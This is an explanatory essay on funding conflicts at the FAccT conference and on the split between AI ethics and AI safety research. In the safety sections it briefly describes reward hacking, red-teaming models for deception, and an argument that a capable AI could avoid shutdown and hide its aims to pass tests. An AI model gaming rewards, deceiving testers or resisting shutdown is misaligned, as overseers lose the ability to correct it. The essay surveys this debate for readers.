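The AI Act, by contrast, exempts systems built solely for scientific research, as well as most development work before a product goes on the market. A university group may publish a program that guesses office workers' emotions, but no company may sell it to European employers for that purpose. Losing those customers may eventually make the research less attractive, but researchers can still submit it to any conference. The rules on general-purpose models affect mainstream machine learning more directly, because the companies that must document and test these models also publish at its conferences. A laboratory that has to publish a summary of its training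 data has a reason to keep better records while collecting it.

Audits can influence researchers even without legal force, because other researchers can copy the method. A year after *Gender Shades*, Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues made reporting results separately for different groups central to the model card. Conference reviewers can also ask for such results, and providing them is much less of a burden for an author than defending a discrimination case.

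## Is the responsible AI community independent of the industry it studies?

An audit is easier to believe if the auditor doesn't depend on the company being audited. Many responsible AI researchers work for such companies or have had grants from them, and the companies also help fund the FAccT conference. Critics within the community call this corporate capture, meaning that companies shape a field's questions and findings by funding or employing its members.

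### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Companies are also accused of ethics washing, which means publishing principles, appointing advisory boards or paying for research to look responsible and avoid regulation, without changing their conduct. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) gives the Partnership on AI as an example. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped to found it in 2016 to study good practice, and universities and civil rights groups also joined. The human rights organisation Access Now later resigned, saying it had not found that the partnership changed the companies' attitudes.

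The charge is hard to prove because one would need to know both what a company intended and what it would have done otherwise. If companies hoped that voluntary principles would prevent regulation, this did not work in Europe, which passed the AI Act.

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned against the opposite mistake in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, a paper at the 2020 FAT* conference. "Ethics bashing" means dismissing ethics altogether because companies misuse it. Bietti thought both the companies and these critics reduce ethics to instruments such as codes and boards. Moral philosophy also helps people work out what they ought to do, including whether an ethics board is a sham or whether a company should build a product at all. Critics who accuse a company of exploiting people are already making a moral argument. On this view, company funding is a good reason to check a researcher's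 argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

### How many have taken company money?

Abdalla and Abdalla checked the websites and published CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley to see whether each had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted professors as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020.

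| Professors | Had company funding | Had none | Unknown | Funded share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| At least one AI ethics paper | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

The 58% figure for ethics covers only the 33 professors whose funding is known. The share for all 49 could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the other 16 had company money, to 71%, if all did. Abdalla and Abdalla also tried a broader definition that included company money for a doctorate or postdoctoral post and any past company job, even an internship. By that definition, 32 of the 33 had a financial tie.

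These definitions are broad. A single small award many years ago counts as much as a laboratory's whole budget, and one fairness paper is enough to make someone an ethics researcher. The sample also leaves out philosophers, lawyers and everyone at less famous universities. The share is the same for AI professors in general, so the table gives no sign that companies favour ethics researchers. But the same grant can create a bigger conflict for an ethics researcher, because a professor who takes Google's money to improve translation software doesn't usually have to judge Google's conduct.

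Abdalla and Abdalla compare the technology companies to the tobacco industry. In 1954, after press reports that smoking caused cancer, American cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in over 400 newspapers. They set up a research council that spent hundreds of millions of dollars at universities. Much of the research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the effects of smoking. Some projects looked for other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets. In a 1990 trial over a smoker's illness, jurors received a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

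Abdalla and Abdalla admit that their comparison between technology and tobacco companies is imperfect. Litigation exposed the tobacco companies' motives, but Abdalla and Abdalla have no proof that technology companies are trying to manipulate academics. They also accept that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that a death from smoking is easier to identify than damage from a recommendation algorithm. They chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it produces, because academics who read early drafts had been defensive. That reaction isn't evidence, but the tobacco case shows how a company can mislead people by paying for sound research on a question that suits it.

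### The Pymetrics audit

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) makes the most detailed case against the community's own conference. Its main example is an audit of Pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants. Applicants complete a series of tasks, and a model scores how closely they resemble the client's successful employees. Christo Wilson of Northeastern University and colleagues found that the software met the federal 80% guideline on hiring, and published the result at FAccT in 2021 as *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*.

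Pymetrics paid for the audit and set its scope. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. Wilson was on FAccT's Executive Committee when the conference accepted the paper. The reviewers may not have known any of this, because FAccT hid authors' names from them and did not require full funding disclosure at that stage. Young and colleagues doubt that the team would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. They also object that the auditors accepted the company's narrow definition of fairness, which leaves out applicants whose disadvantages don't fit the legal categories.

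The auditors defended the arrangement as a "cooperative audit", which gave them access that outsiders lack. Buolamwini and Gebru could test face-analysis programs by sending them photographs, but Pymetrics kept its source code and the design of its models as trade secrets. It let Wilson's team examine both. The team wrote that it had worked with complete independence and that Pymetrics had not written or altered the audit's methods or results. The team also disclosed the funding and the limits on its work in the paper.

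These safeguards make it less likely that the company changed the findings, but a company can still avoid an embarrassing result by leaving the relevant test out of the contract. The audit is still reasonable evidence for its narrow conclusion, and Young and colleagues don't show that any of its results were wrong. They also disclosed a possible conflict of their own, since they knew the founder of a company that competes with Pymetrics.

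Pymetrics went on to advertise its product as "independently audited". Under the definition of an external audit cited in Wilson's paper, the auditors should have had neither privileged access nor formal ties to the company. Young and colleagues also argue that Pymetrics exploited the paper's acceptance at FAccT in its marketing, but the company post they cite dates from May 2020, months before the 2021 conference. Since Pymetrics was already publicizing the audit, FAccT can at most have made the claim more credible.

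Client-paid audits have since become routine under New York's hiring law. Clients also pay financial auditors, who work to detailed professional standards and can lose their licences, but AI auditors have few comparable rules.

### Findings, questions and legitimacy

The most serious claim about company money is that it biases findings. There is strong evidence of this in medicine, where reviews of clinical trials cited by Young and colleagues show that company-funded studies are more likely to favour the sponsor's product. These studies may use rigorous methods, but companies can leave bad results unpublished or interpret mixed results in their product's favour.

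The evidence on AI ethics is much thinner. Google tried to stop its employees from putting their names to "Stochastic Parrots", and Abdalla and Abdalla cite a Reuters report that the company told some of its scientists to "strike a positive tone". Both cases involve the company's own staff, whom it can control more directly than a professor it funds. Neither Abdalla and Abdalla nor Young and colleagues compare the conclusions of AI papers with and without company funding, as medical researchers have done with trials. There are also clear exceptions, such as *Gender Shades*, which exposed the errors of Microsoft's own program while Timnit Gebru was working at Microsoft Research.

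A second claim is that industry funding narrows the questions researchers ask, as tobacco industry funding did. Professors who need grants have a reason to propose projects that a company will like, even if nobody tells them to. Researchers who want to study a company from the inside often have to sign a confidentiality agreement, which limits what they can report. One respondent to Laufer and colleagues' questionnaire said that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research".

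This is plausible but difficult to test, because nobody records the projects that researchers decide not to start. The community's early preference for mathematical fairness fits the claim, but a simpler explanation is that computer scientists like problems they can prove things about. Company money also hasn't kept political questions out of FAccT. More than a fifth of the papers that FAccT accepted in 2026 were mainly about power relations or law and policy, although these categories don't show how many criticised a sponsor.

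The third claim, that funding buys legitimacy, has the best evidence, partly because it can be true even if nobody's research is biased. Abdalla and Abdalla report that Eric Schmidt, then at Google, cited a Google-funded paper in a letter to Congress without disclosing the funding. Young and colleagues describe how Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, presented the work of two research groups to Congress as independent evidence, although Twitter had been collaborating closely with both. We don't know whether either example changed a lawmaker's mind, but both show that companies find academic support useful, which gives researchers a reason to be careful about whose money they take.

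### Who pays for FAccT?

FAccT suspended Google as a sponsor in 2021, after the company dismissed Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. According to Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit*, an organiser said the suspension was in the community's best interests while the conference reconsidered its policy. CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding* notes that FAccT still took money that year from DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company. In 2022 the steering committee rejected Google and Meta, while DeepMind, Amazon and Microsoft remained sponsors.

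*FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023), a report the conference commissioned, acknowledges that such votes may simply punish whichever company has recently been in the news. It also includes unusually detailed accounts of the conference's finances. Sponsors contributed $365,000 in 2022, which covered nearly half of the conference's costs, and 71% of the sponsorship money came from companies. Registration fees brought in only $187,000.

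Barocas and Hildebrandt make a reasonable case for taking company money, which works a little like a tax on the firms that cause many of the problems FAccT studies. Foundations are the obvious alternative, but many got their wealth from the same industry and still invest in it. An academic conference that applies to them may also take grants away from campaign groups that have fewer funding options. Government support is small. The National Science Foundation typically gave $15,000 to $25,000 to each computer science conference it sponsored. Still, a conference that relies on company money will find it hard to refuse a sponsor's demands.

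The review also found that 18 of the 72 steering committee members had ties to companies that often sponsor conferences, and seven of the 18 were at Microsoft. Barocas works at Microsoft Research, and the review discloses his conflict of interest.

Under FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, sponsors have no say over papers, speakers or prizes, and their money goes into a common fund. A company that pays $75,000 gets a mention in the opening and closing remarks, its logo on display, eight free places and the contact details of attendees who agree to share them. Steering committee members have at least a week to object to a proposed sponsor, and two objections lead to a vote. The policy states that accepting money doesn't mean endorsing the sponsor. In 2020, Facebook entertained attendees at a restaurant in Barcelona, but FAccT no longer supports events that sponsors hold to recruit staff or promote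 their brands.

The policy leaves out three of the review's stronger proposals. Barocas and Hildebrandt wanted to cap each sponsor's share of the sponsorship money at 20% and set quotas for each sector's share. They also thought committee members should not vote on a sponsor if they worked for, or received money from, that sponsor or a direct competitor. Company employees still hold senior positions at FAccT. According to FAccT, one of the four programme chairs for 2026 came from Google Research, and its *Community Agreements* lists a Microsoft Research employee on the Executive Committee.

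The disclosure rules for authors became stricter and then looser. In 2022 authors had to acknowledge any funding that directly supported their paper. For 2023, FAccT's *Funding Sources Disclosure* followed the model of medical journals and required authors with accepted papers to describe each funder's part in the study and list relevant financial interests from the previous 36 months. But the guide for the 2025 conference, FAccT (2024), made the conflict-of-interest statement optional.

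A statement on competing interests is still optional in the latest guide, FAccT (2026). The guide requires a statement on generative AI, but it doesn't require authors to say whether a company paid for the study. ACM's general publication policies also apply, so authors may still have some duty to disclose this. Authors who write a competing interests statement must leave it out of the version reviewers see, since it could reveal who they are. Reviewers of another paper like the Pymetrics audit could therefore still not know who paid for it.

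### Who is missing?

Young and colleagues think the companies' presence leaves too little room for people harmed by AI systems. They found activists in the conference's workshops and side events, but rarely among the main speakers. The steering committee's 2023 membership list partly supports this view. Only four of the 72 members worked for advocacy or policy groups, such as Amnesty International, while 18 had company ties.

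In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) read 526 papers from the first four years of FAccT and AIES and graded how seriously each dealt with the unequal effects of AI. They found no mention of any effect on individuals or groups in 40% of the papers, and only a passing mention in another 31%. Many papers used the COMPAS data to make predictions fairer without examining why police arrest some people more than others. But the share of all papers that mentioned no effects fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021, while the share that dealt substantively with unequal effects rose from 12% to 37%.

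Annotators agreed closely on the grades, but other readers might reject the standard behind them. Birhane and colleagues marked a few papers as "inadequate", including one on a system that predicted who was likely to be arrested again so that Los Angeles could offer them social services. They thought the paper gave too little attention to racism in the justice system. A reader who cared mainly about getting those people help might have given it a higher grade. The study also measures whose problems the papers discuss, not who gets to write them.

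In *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), Ali Akbar Septiandri and colleagues examined where research participants came from. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, a psychologists' term for the narrow population behind many studies of human behaviour. Of 128 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022 with human participants from identifiable countries, 84% used only people from Western countries and 63% used only Americans. Nearly all the variety came from researchers who ran their own surveys or interviews, so reusing convenient datasets seems to be part of the problem. New rules on sponsorship wouldn't fix that.

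Cutting off company money could even make attendance less diverse. In 2022 FAccT spent $190,000 on travel support and accessibility grants and another $80,000 on its diversity scholars and a community keynote, a total equal to about three-quarters of what its sponsors gave. Without that money, Microsoft could still send its researchers, but a student from Nairobi or an organiser from a small campaign group might not be able to attend.

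## Why do AI ethics and AI safety researchers work apart?

AI safety researchers share the AI ethics community's worry that companies are building AI carelessly, but they publish mostly outside FAccT. In 2022 Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year of safety work at OpenAI, joked that the two communities "despise each other" like the rival Judean liberation fronts in a Monty Python film. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) thinks the joke goes too far but is truer than one might wish.

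### Two histories

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could escape their control and even wipe them out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned this worry into engineering problems, such as how to prevent reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and how to supervise a system whose work people can't fully check. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has strongly influenced AI safety and treats preventing human extinction as a priority.

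AI ethics draws more on the social sciences, law and applied philosophy than AI safety does. When a system does harm, a safety researcher tends to suspect that it has the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher is more likely to ask who chose the objective and whose interests it serves.

The two communities also have different funders. Outside AI companies, much of the funding for AI safety has come from donors close to effective altruism, especially Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, which support many social justice groups, helped start Timnit Gebru's institute DAIR. Both communities also depend on AI companies for jobs.

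Ethics researchers have FAccT and AIES, while safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to their subject and often publish on laboratory websites or internet forums. Their standards of evidence differ too. Ethics researchers typically audit products that people already use, but safety researchers may put a model in an invented situation to see whether it will deceive its users, a kind of test known as red-teaming. Ethics researchers can find these situations contrived, a view reflected in FAccT's early rule against "purely hypothetical" problems. Safety researchers answer that waiting for real victims would be reckless for some failures.

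Both communities have reason to claim the word "responsible", because it helps determine which risks governments and companies pay people to reduce. The "responsible AI" teams that companies set up in the late 2010s worked largely on fairness. In 2023 Anthropic called its rules for models with dangerous abilities the "Responsible Scaling Policy".

### The letters of 2023

The quarrel reached the newspapers in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't. Other AI research could continue. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio were among the first of more than 31,000 people to sign. Musk's foundation was the institute's largest listed donor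 in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

The letter's first citation was "Stochastic Parrots", and the paper's four listed authors objected within days. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic images and text. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds overshadowed these proposals. They wanted to discuss the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They asked for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also pointed out that a footnote in the letter listed eugenics among technologies with only "potentially" catastrophic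 effects.

The letter's signatories had asked for audits, liability for harm and new regulators, and had warned about propaganda, so Gebru and colleagues weren't quite fair to say it addressed none of the ongoing harms. But the signatories wrote about propaganda and lost jobs mainly as possible future harms, and didn't mention the people who label the data. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

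The laboratories did not pause. In May, more than 350 people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023), so critics could now point out that some of the people warning about AI were also building it.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

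Some critics argue that warnings about AI catastrophe serve the companies that build AI. A company head who warns that a product might end the world is also telling investors how powerful it is. Nobody can sue yet over a future danger, and the company's own engineers look like the natural people to consult about it. On this view, officials who spend a year preparing for superintelligence also have less time for present harms, such as the arrest of a man because of a false facial recognition match. Not everyone who makes this argument accuses safety researchers of bad faith, and it applies equally if they are sincere and companies find their fears convenient.

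In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. For the argument to hold, such talk must have effects, such as more hype and investment or a bigger public role for technology executives, and those effects must draw attention away from present harms. It is doubtful that talk of extinction caused the investment, because ChatGPT by itself is a simpler explanation. Swoboda and colleagues take the point about executives more seriously, because executives who oppose regulation while offering to regulate themselves could well distract lawmakers.

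Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 Americans and Britons, some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Reading about the threat to humanity made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but it did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants thought these harms more likely than a catastrophe, whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who read about the threat to humanity rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the larger third experiment found no such drop.

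This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people can worry about only one thing at a time, but it is little evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, and a foundation with a fixed budget does have to choose what to fund. Häggström cites a study by Grunewald, who found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in the months after the 2023 letters. That at least shows the field didn't shrink, though ChatGPT may have helped both communities at once.

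### The case for preparing early

Häggström, a mathematician who mainly sympathizes with AI safety, makes the opposing case. He argues that evolution produced human intelligence by blind search, so engineers can probably build something better, perhaps soon. Unless they take great care, its goals may differ from ours. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, and a system clever enough to hide its aims could pass its tests. If all this is right, a community that studies only documented harm will start work too late, because the first clear case could be a catastrophe from which humanity can't recover.

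*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds the ordinary risk-management argument that the worse a possible accident is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, and few people would board a plane with those odds. Such figures are guesses, however, and someone who doubts that anyone can estimate the chance well will find 5% little more persuasive than 0.005%. An argument that depends on enormous stakes can also justify spending almost anything on almost any imagined disaster.

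Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, called existential risk a "ghost story" in 2023. The argument for that risk has since become harder to dismiss. AI has solved a famous mathematical problem, so the premise about AI's capabilities is much easier to accept. OpenAI shelved a model that failed its alignment tests, which suggests that keeping models to their instructions is difficult in practice. Neither event shows that an AI system would try to seize power, which remains the argument's weakest premise.

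Häggström also noticed that demands for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Safety researchers rarely objected to work on bias, only to the claim that their own work was harmful. Ethics researchers may have more reason to complain because they have less money and fewer allies in government. Häggström also criticizes ethicists who dismiss existential risk for rarely explaining why and for giving weak reasons when they do, which suggests to him that they have no strong ones.

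### How far apart are they?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for the divide in 3,555 papers. The 1,775 ethics papers were everything FAccT and AIES had published up to July 2025. The 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier set of peer-reviewed work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and give it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how seriously a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the two fields. The integration score measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high, and the combinations of high and low scores give four "modes". In the mode they call disengagement, which contains 95.4% of the papers, both scores are low. The other 163 papers divide as follows.

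| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 24 | 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 | 6 | 32 |

The 95.4% figure is less dramatic than it sounds. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but the scores can't show whether a paper's silence was deliberate. Someone who makes an image classifier more resistant to noise may have nothing to say about hiring discrimination, and most papers in any field don't discuss neighbouring fields. Without the same figure for another pair of fields, such as computer vision and robotics, nobody can tell whether 95.4% is high. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers at least mentioned the other field.

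The scoring is also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, only 100 of which the model had called disengaged. Their agreement with the model was modest at first (kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. If the model was wrong about 1% of the papers it called disengaged, it mislabeled about 34 papers, more than the whole confrontation group.

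Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing, while safety papers more often combined the two fields' concerns. This fits Häggström's impression. But most of the safety papers that combined them put ethical concerns next to their own without discussing what ethics researchers argue.

Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 ethics or safety papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. They describe the links between the communities as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the ethics and safety labels at random, so most of that concentration comes from the general structure of co-authorship networks. Many people have also worked on subjects from both fields. Among authors with two or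 more papers, 51% had used keywords from both.

### Working on the same problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the two communities to work together on problems that neither can solve alone, without having to merge or agree about the future of humanity. For example, a filter that removes toxic text can also remove harmless text by or about minorities, so researchers should study how safety measures affect fairness and vice versa. Researchers in both fields also doubt that benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, and could develop a common standard of evidence. At present, the fields overlap mostly in work on values and governance. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, which was a subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers.

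*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen presented at AIES, had already argued that present harms can make later catastrophes more likely. The pause letter also cited the paper, but this did not win over the critics.

Goodwill won't resolve every disagreement between the two groups. For example, safety researchers often want to restrict powerful models that anyone could download and misuse, while many in AI ethics fear leaving such models to a few companies, and a laboratory can't both publish a model and withhold it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that confrontation can be useful because it shows whose evidence is taken seriously, and that bringing the groups together could weaken demands that should stay strong. They also left funding and political beliefs out of their analysis, though they say these may be the main causes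 of the hostility. If so, joint papers on toxic-text filters won't end it. Kasirzadeh is affiliated with Google DeepMind as well as a university, which won't reassure people who suspect that companies want their critics to be more cooperative.

Some efforts to bring the communities together are under way, including the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Roytburg and Miller welcome it, but note that even its call for papers tends to put the two subjects in separate tracks.

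### New alliances, and a new position

By September 2026, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) described a range of competing factions rather than two sides. Some of the old opponents had begun to sign the same documents. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. It also calls for legal liability for developers, protection for children and limits on AI monopolies. Its endorsers include the Future of Life Institute, Bengio, several labour unions, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon and Whittaker, who had dismissed fears about superintelligence as a ghost story three years earlier. They may have very different reasons for supporting its 34 principles, but their agreement is a change from 2023, when the two sides could hardly agree on what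 the problems were.

Others have not changed their position. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, call it "untenable" to recognise the technology's harms and still allow for responsible use. They describe chatbots as "synthetic text extruding machines". Their objections to the companies' conduct don't depend on that description, which is hard to reconcile with what the systems did in mathematics the following month. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argues that such attitudes have led the political left to mock AI and leave debate about its future to the right.

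*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) rejects both camps' assumptions. Narayanan comes from fairness research and wrote a textbook on it with Barocas and Hardt, the founders of FAT/ML. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, rather than to a separate species. The 2026 essay sorts opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, such as laws, habits and organisations.

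Kapoor and colleagues argue that many company heads take only AI's power seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. They say the same of some of the industry's fiercest critics, who think slowing AI down is the main way to stay safe. Others see the obstacles clearly but want to protect existing jobs and institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues say too few people take both the power and the obstacles seriously. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still take years, and they want someone to ask whether trials could safely be faster. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and consider society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

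Resilience is a promising subject for both communities, because a hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker is a criminal or a runaway AI system. But the chart doesn't settle their dispute. A safety researcher can object that human institutions may stop setting the pace once AI does AI research by itself. Kapoor and colleagues are testing that possibility. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers written by AI agents, though those agents will soon be out of date. An AI ethics researcher can object that the essay starts from the premise that AI has broad benefits and treats resistance to self-driving cars as an obstacle to progress, when the people resisting may not want the product. Kapoor and colleagues also have an interest in finding a gap in the debate, since they published the essay to announce a new research organisation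 that would fill it.
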